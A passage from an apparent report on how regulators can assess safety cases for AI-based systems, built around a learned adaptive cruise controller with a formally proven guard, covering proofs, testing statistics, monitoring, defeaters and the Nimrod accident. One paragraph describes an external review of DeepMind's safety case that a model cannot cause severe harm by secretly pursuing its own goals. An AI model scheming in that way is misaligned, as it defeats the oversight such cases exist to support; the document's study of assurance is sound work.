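| Someone uses the car outside its operating domain | Partly covers it: a monitor can notice some departures and slow the car | Misses it: the results apply only to conditions like those in the test | Misses it: the theorem doesn't apply when its assumptions are false |
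| The car differs from its design | Misses it: the argument describes the design | Covers all but rare differences: the test runs the finished car | Partly covers it: a proof about the compiled code covers the program but not the wiring |
| Something changes after approval | Partly covers it: the guarantee survives retraining but not weaker brakes | Misses it: the results describe the old version | Partly covers it: a proof about the guard survives retraining, but one about the network doesn't |
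| A hazard exists that nobody foresaw | Misses it: the guard enforces only limits that someone thought of | Partly covers it: tests may expose the hazard if it is common enough | Misses it: nobody has written a theorem about it |

Only testing can reveal a wrong specification or an unforeseen hazard, so even a complete proof can't replace it. But tests before approval can't cover later changes or use outside the operating domain. A regulator therefore also needs information from cars in service.

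### How the evidence combines

An architectural guarantee or a proof says that the constraint holds if the assumptions do. A violation therefore requires a false assumption or a mistake in the argument, and over any period of driving

P(violation) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(the argument is wrong).

Suppose the perception system exceeds its assumed error bound once in 100,000 hours. A perfect proof makes the second term zero but doesn't change the first, so it supports no better claim than one violation in 100,000 hours. By the 3/p rule, showing that rate takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, or 125 days with 100 cars running day and night. Even a system that failed at a tenth of the claimed rate would have only a 74% chance of passing this test.

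With a proof, engineers can therefore test the assumptions instead of the whole claim. They can measure the brakes on a track and the delay on a workbench, and they don't need to repeat either test when they retrain the learned controller. But the failure rates of the assumptions add up. If the brakes fall short once in a million hours and the guard runs late equally often, the total rises to 1.2 failures in 100,000 hours, and further work on the proof won't reduce it.

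The real crash rate may be lower, because a wrong speed estimate does no harm unless the car ahead then brakes hard. If that happened in one case in 100, there would be one crash in 10 million hours. The developers would need evidence for the one-in-100 figure, since heavy spray could both confuse the sensors and make the driver ahead brake.

A mistake in the argument is a different kind of risk, because every car would follow the same wrong rule. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how testing can add to the confidence gained from examining a design. An evaluator who is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and then sees it run for n hours without a failure, can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. They would use this to release a system in stages. For example, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would support a first year in which 200 cars each drive 500 hours, and a year without failures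 would support a larger fleet in the next.

The first users bear more risk under this scheme, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable if the risk is tolerable from the start. But the 95% has to come from understanding the design, and they don't think anyone can yet understand a learned component well enough. The method therefore suits the guard much better than a neural network that estimates the gap.

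### A minimum file

The following file is a recommendation, and no authority yet asks for it in this form.

| Part of the file | Contents for the cruise controller |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | On dry motorways, at up to 30 m/s and starting from a safe gap, the car doesn't hit the vehicle ahead, whatever the learned controller proposes. The claim includes a maximum failure rate |
| Assumptions | Each one with its own evidence and estimated failure rate |
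| Trusted base | The guard's program, the chip and the proof's model of it, the radar, the brake system and the proof checker |
| Proof | The theorem, every definition it uses and the proof files, in a form that two independent checkers can read |
| Tests of the whole car | Attempts to cause a collision, with a program that always demands full acceleration in place of the learned controller, and with faults such as a misaligned radar |
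| Monitoring | How often each assumption fails in service, and when the developers must report it |
| Changes that void the approval | Any change to the guard, the brakes, the tyres, the sensors or the operating domain that the evidence doesn't cover |

The regulator should also require the developer to state which situations the claim excludes, such as a van cutting in too close, and how often they occur. If a van cuts in too close once in every 50 hours of ordinary traffic, the theorem stops applying that often, and the regulator needs separate evidence about how the car handles cut-ins.

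The assumptions need the most detail.

| Assumption | Evidence before approval | What the car records in service |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Track tests with worn tyres, a full load and the steepest permitted slope | The deceleration in every hard stop |
| The car responds within 0.5 seconds | Measurements on production hardware under the heaviest computing load | The delay in every intervention |
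| The vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Brake tests of vehicles on sale in the region | Every vehicle that brakes harder |
| The gap is right to within 2 m and the speed to within 1 m/s | 300,000 hours of comparison with an independent instrument | Every large disagreement with a second sensor |
| The road is dry | Tests of the detector that recognises wet roads | Every hard stop in which the tyres slip |

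One of these assumptions, the limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, would probably fail immediately. Koopman and colleagues allowed for braking at up to 9.8 m/s², which increases the safe gap from 83 m to about 93 m. The developers could discover the problem from published brake tests before building anything.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) calls measurements like those in the last column safety performance indicators. Each one checks whether a claim in the safety case is still true. In the paper's example, a system that detects people might raise an alarm after missing someone in five successive frames. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet much safer over time, even if some repairs are imperfect. This is a good reason to require monitoring, but it doesn't justify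 accepting weak evidence at the start.

The regulator should choose some of the test cases for the whole car itself, after the developers have fixed the software version. Otherwise the developers could tune the car to a known list.

### What approval should rest on

Engineers disagree about which kind of evidence should come first. Those who favor proof argue that only a proof covers every situation in a stated set, and that a regulator can recheck in hours a proof that took the developers months to write. AI has also made proofs much easier to write. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would extend this approach to far more capable systems. In the cruise controller, proof works well for the guard but much less well for perception, because nobody can write the specification for it.

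Others would start from measured performance, because the public wants to know how many people get hurt. A measured injury rate includes the effects of wrong specifications, poor sensors and hazards that nobody foresaw. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of machine-learning models are so easy to find that a perfect model is unlikely for any real application. They would set statistical requirements for the whole system and then work out what each component has to achieve. Waymo's injury record shows how persuasive measured rates can be, but a new product has no record, and counting cases is no use for a harm that must never happen even once.

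A third approach is to use process-based standards, which *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, describes as essentially specifying only the evidence that developers must produce. Applicants know in advance what to do, and auditors can hold every company to the same requirements. Airliners' safety record is a strong argument for this approach. But the requirements work because engineers learned over decades which steps prevent failures in conventional software, and they have no comparable experience with neural networks.

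A safety case adds an explicit argument that connects the evidence to the claim, so it can use each kind of evidence where it is strongest. The cruise controller's case could combine a proof of the gap rule, tests of the brakes and perception, and a factory audit to check that every car contains the guard the developers proved correct.

Safety cases and fixed rules can also work together. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended both, and that Britain and Australia now use both offshore. Regulators should likewise require a safety case but set the maximum failure rates themselves, along with exact rules, such as the cut-in formula, wherever engineers can write them.

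### The Nimrod and the objections to safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser (Parallel Project Training, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (London Review of Books, *Normalisation of deviance*).

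Haddon-Cave's 2009 review concluded that the Nimrod's safety case "missed the key dangers" and that competent work would have prevented the loss. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

More generally, people who argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The cruise controller's developers, for example, might test its brakes only with new tyres. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms made by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that avoiding the bias completely is extremely difficult and may be impossible. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil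 and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safe.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data didn't support this. He cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. To counter confirmation bias, he recommended a capable regulator that challenges every case. Wilkinson was defending a system he had helped to build, since he spent ten years at Britain's offshore regulator and helped to design Australia's.

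Researchers who work on safety cases concede more than he does. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, because most of it comes from interviews and accounts of successful projects. They accept confirmation bias as a credible objection but reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also note that few safety methods have good evidence. A controlled comparison would require a company to assure the same system twice, and no manager is likely to pay for that.

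The Nimrod accident is therefore strong evidence that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but weak evidence that another method would do better. The review didn't try to abolish safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, which included a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

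### Searching for reasons to reject the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby developed the Assurance 2.0 method partly in response to confirmation bias. Authors and reviewers have to search for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. For example, a defeater for the claim "The brakes deliver 4 m/s²" is "not with worn tyres on a steep slope". The developers can refute this with a test, or they can accept it and change the car or the claim. If they can do neither, they may record it as a residual doubt and explain why the risk is tolerable. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete until they have dealt with every defeater in one of these ways.

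Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want authors to record each defeater and how they resolved it, so that reviewers don't have to repeat the work. *Defeater Cards* (2026) has a template for recording the claim in doubt, the assumptions behind it, the events that could trigger the problem, the monitoring and the residual risk. A regulator could ask for at least one card for each assumption. The idea is already familiar in industry, since 12 of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) had used arguments of this kind.

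Developers can still choose doubts that are easy to refute, so outsiders should look for doubts too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review. Google DeepMind had argued that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that the case didn't define "severe harm", and that "internal deployment" could mean a few teams or a company of about 185,000 people.

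The reviewers also challenged a central step in the argument, that a model would need to be as skilled at concealment as a top human to cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had concealed anything. The review was useful, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how many flaws the reviewers missed.

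*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, describes an older experiment in which two reviewers separately read an argument for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. One found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four fallacies appeared on both lists. All four were of one type, and most fallacies of that type came from a single repeated inference that one reviewer had stopped marking. Among the other types, the two reviewers found ten and three fallacies, with no overlap.

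In a second argument they found ten and eight, again with four in common. Biologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and the same formula gives

10 × 8/4 = 20 fallacies,

of which the reviewers had found 14 between them. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, so the true total is probably higher. The reviewers weren't experts in air traffic and looked only at the reasoning, so the numbers say little about how well specialists spot dangerous errors. Even so, regulators should have at least two people review a case separately and compare their lists before any discussion. A small overlap would be a warning that many flaws remain.

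AI can help search for defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one of them for an adaptive cruise control. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), four language models were useful assistants but sometimes invented problems or gave vague advice. Current models are much stronger and may do better. A regulator can test this by planting errors and checking whether the models find them.

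### What regulators can check themselves

A regulator can do some of the most valuable checks with a small staff. An engineer can read the exact claim, compare it with the developers' advertising and rerun the proof on the regulator's own computer. Inspectors can test a production car on a track. These checks would expose a theorem about cars that never brake, or a guard that nobody had connected.

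Judging the perception data or the hazard analysis takes more specialised knowledge. EASA advises aviation authorities to form a group that covers safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. It also suggests deciding early what the authority can review itself and what needs independent assessment. Locherer and colleagues cite a warning that Europe could have too few notified bodies for AI safety components, so outside help may be scarce. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single published argument. At that rate, an authority that receives 30 such cases a year would need about ten full-time reviewers. Pay and status may affect recruitment. Wilkinson observes that both seemed somewhat higher at the British and Australian offshore regulators than in the United States, at least in the past.

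Regulators often delegate work instead. The FAA lets authorised employees of manufacturers do much of its certification work. It did so for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose safety analysis made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react to a failure. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still contained errors. Delegation can work for tasks with a clear right answer, such as running a list of tests. A regulator should itself make the decisions about the claim, the acceptable failure rate and the assumptions that could kill people if wrong. It should also choose any outside reviewer and recover the cost from the applicant, so that the reviewer doesn't depend on the company for its next contract.

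The regulator should publish the claim and its assumptions too. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) lists failure to communicate with the public as one of the three main ways AI assurance can fail. Drivers who know that a guarantee covers only dry roads are less likely to rely on it in the rain.

### Approval after a change

An approval should state which changes it permits and which evidence the developers must renew. The recommended conditions for the cruise controller follow.

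| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| The developers retrain the learned controller | Tests of the whole car, because the controller may need the guard more often |
| They change the guard | The proof and the tests of the whole car |
| They retrain a network that estimates the gap | The 300,000 hours of perception testing and the tests of the whole car |
| They fit different brakes or tyres | The braking tests, and the proof if the car can no longer deliver 4 m/s² |
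| They allow wet roads | The claim, the assumptions, the proof and all the tests |

Retraining the perception network is by far the most expensive of these software changes, so developers have a good reason to make the guard measure the gap with a conventional radar that seldom changes.

Software can enforce part of this. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* demonstrates a prototype that uses a cryptographic hash to link each piece of evidence to the exact version it describes, and blocks any release that lacks the required evidence. The hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. If each car reported its guard's hash when it started, a regulator could find cars with an unapproved guard. However, a hash can't show whether the evidence is good.

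The surroundings can also change while the car stays the same. If manufacturers start selling vehicles with much stronger brakes, the assumed limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake may become false for every approved car. The DeepMind reviewers recommend asking how long a safety case stays valid and why. An approval could expire after a fixed period, perhaps three years, unless the monitoring data still support each assumption.

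### How demands should grow with the possible harm

EASA wants the effort to match both the risk and how much people rely on the AI. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the mix of evidence should also change with the risk. For modest risks, the argument can rely mostly on tests and experience in service, with some analysis to justify the assumptions. As the possible harm grows, the argument has to rely more on analysis such as formal proof, and the tests mainly check the assumptions.

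The size of the fleet matters as much as the harm from a single failure. If each car drives 500 hours a year and fails once in 100,000 hours, 1,000 cars will have about five failures a year and a million cars about 5,000. To keep a million cars to five failures a year, the rate must fall to one in 100 million hours. Showing this takes 300 million failure-free hours, which only a large fleet already in service could supply. A regulator should therefore limit the number of cars at first and raise the limit as the evidence grows.

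The recommended scale for products like the cruise controller has three steps:

- If a failure could cause only inconvenience or minor damage, the developers can assess the product themselves, but they should still write down the exact claim and its assumptions.
- If it could seriously injure or kill someone, the regulator should require the whole file, two separate reviews and a limited first release.
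- If it could kill many people, the regulator should also require a proof about the guard's compiled code, and a guard that works without learned perception.

Some harms are so great that neither testing nor proof could provide enough evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that risks to humanity's existence might call for a failure rate of about one per trillion hours, which would take three trillion hours of testing to show. Nobody could test for that long, and a proof would still depend on assumptions about the world that nobody could test to the same standard. For such harms, a regulator should require the developers to reduce the harm the system could do, for example by removing its access to dangerous equipment, and refuse approval if they can't.
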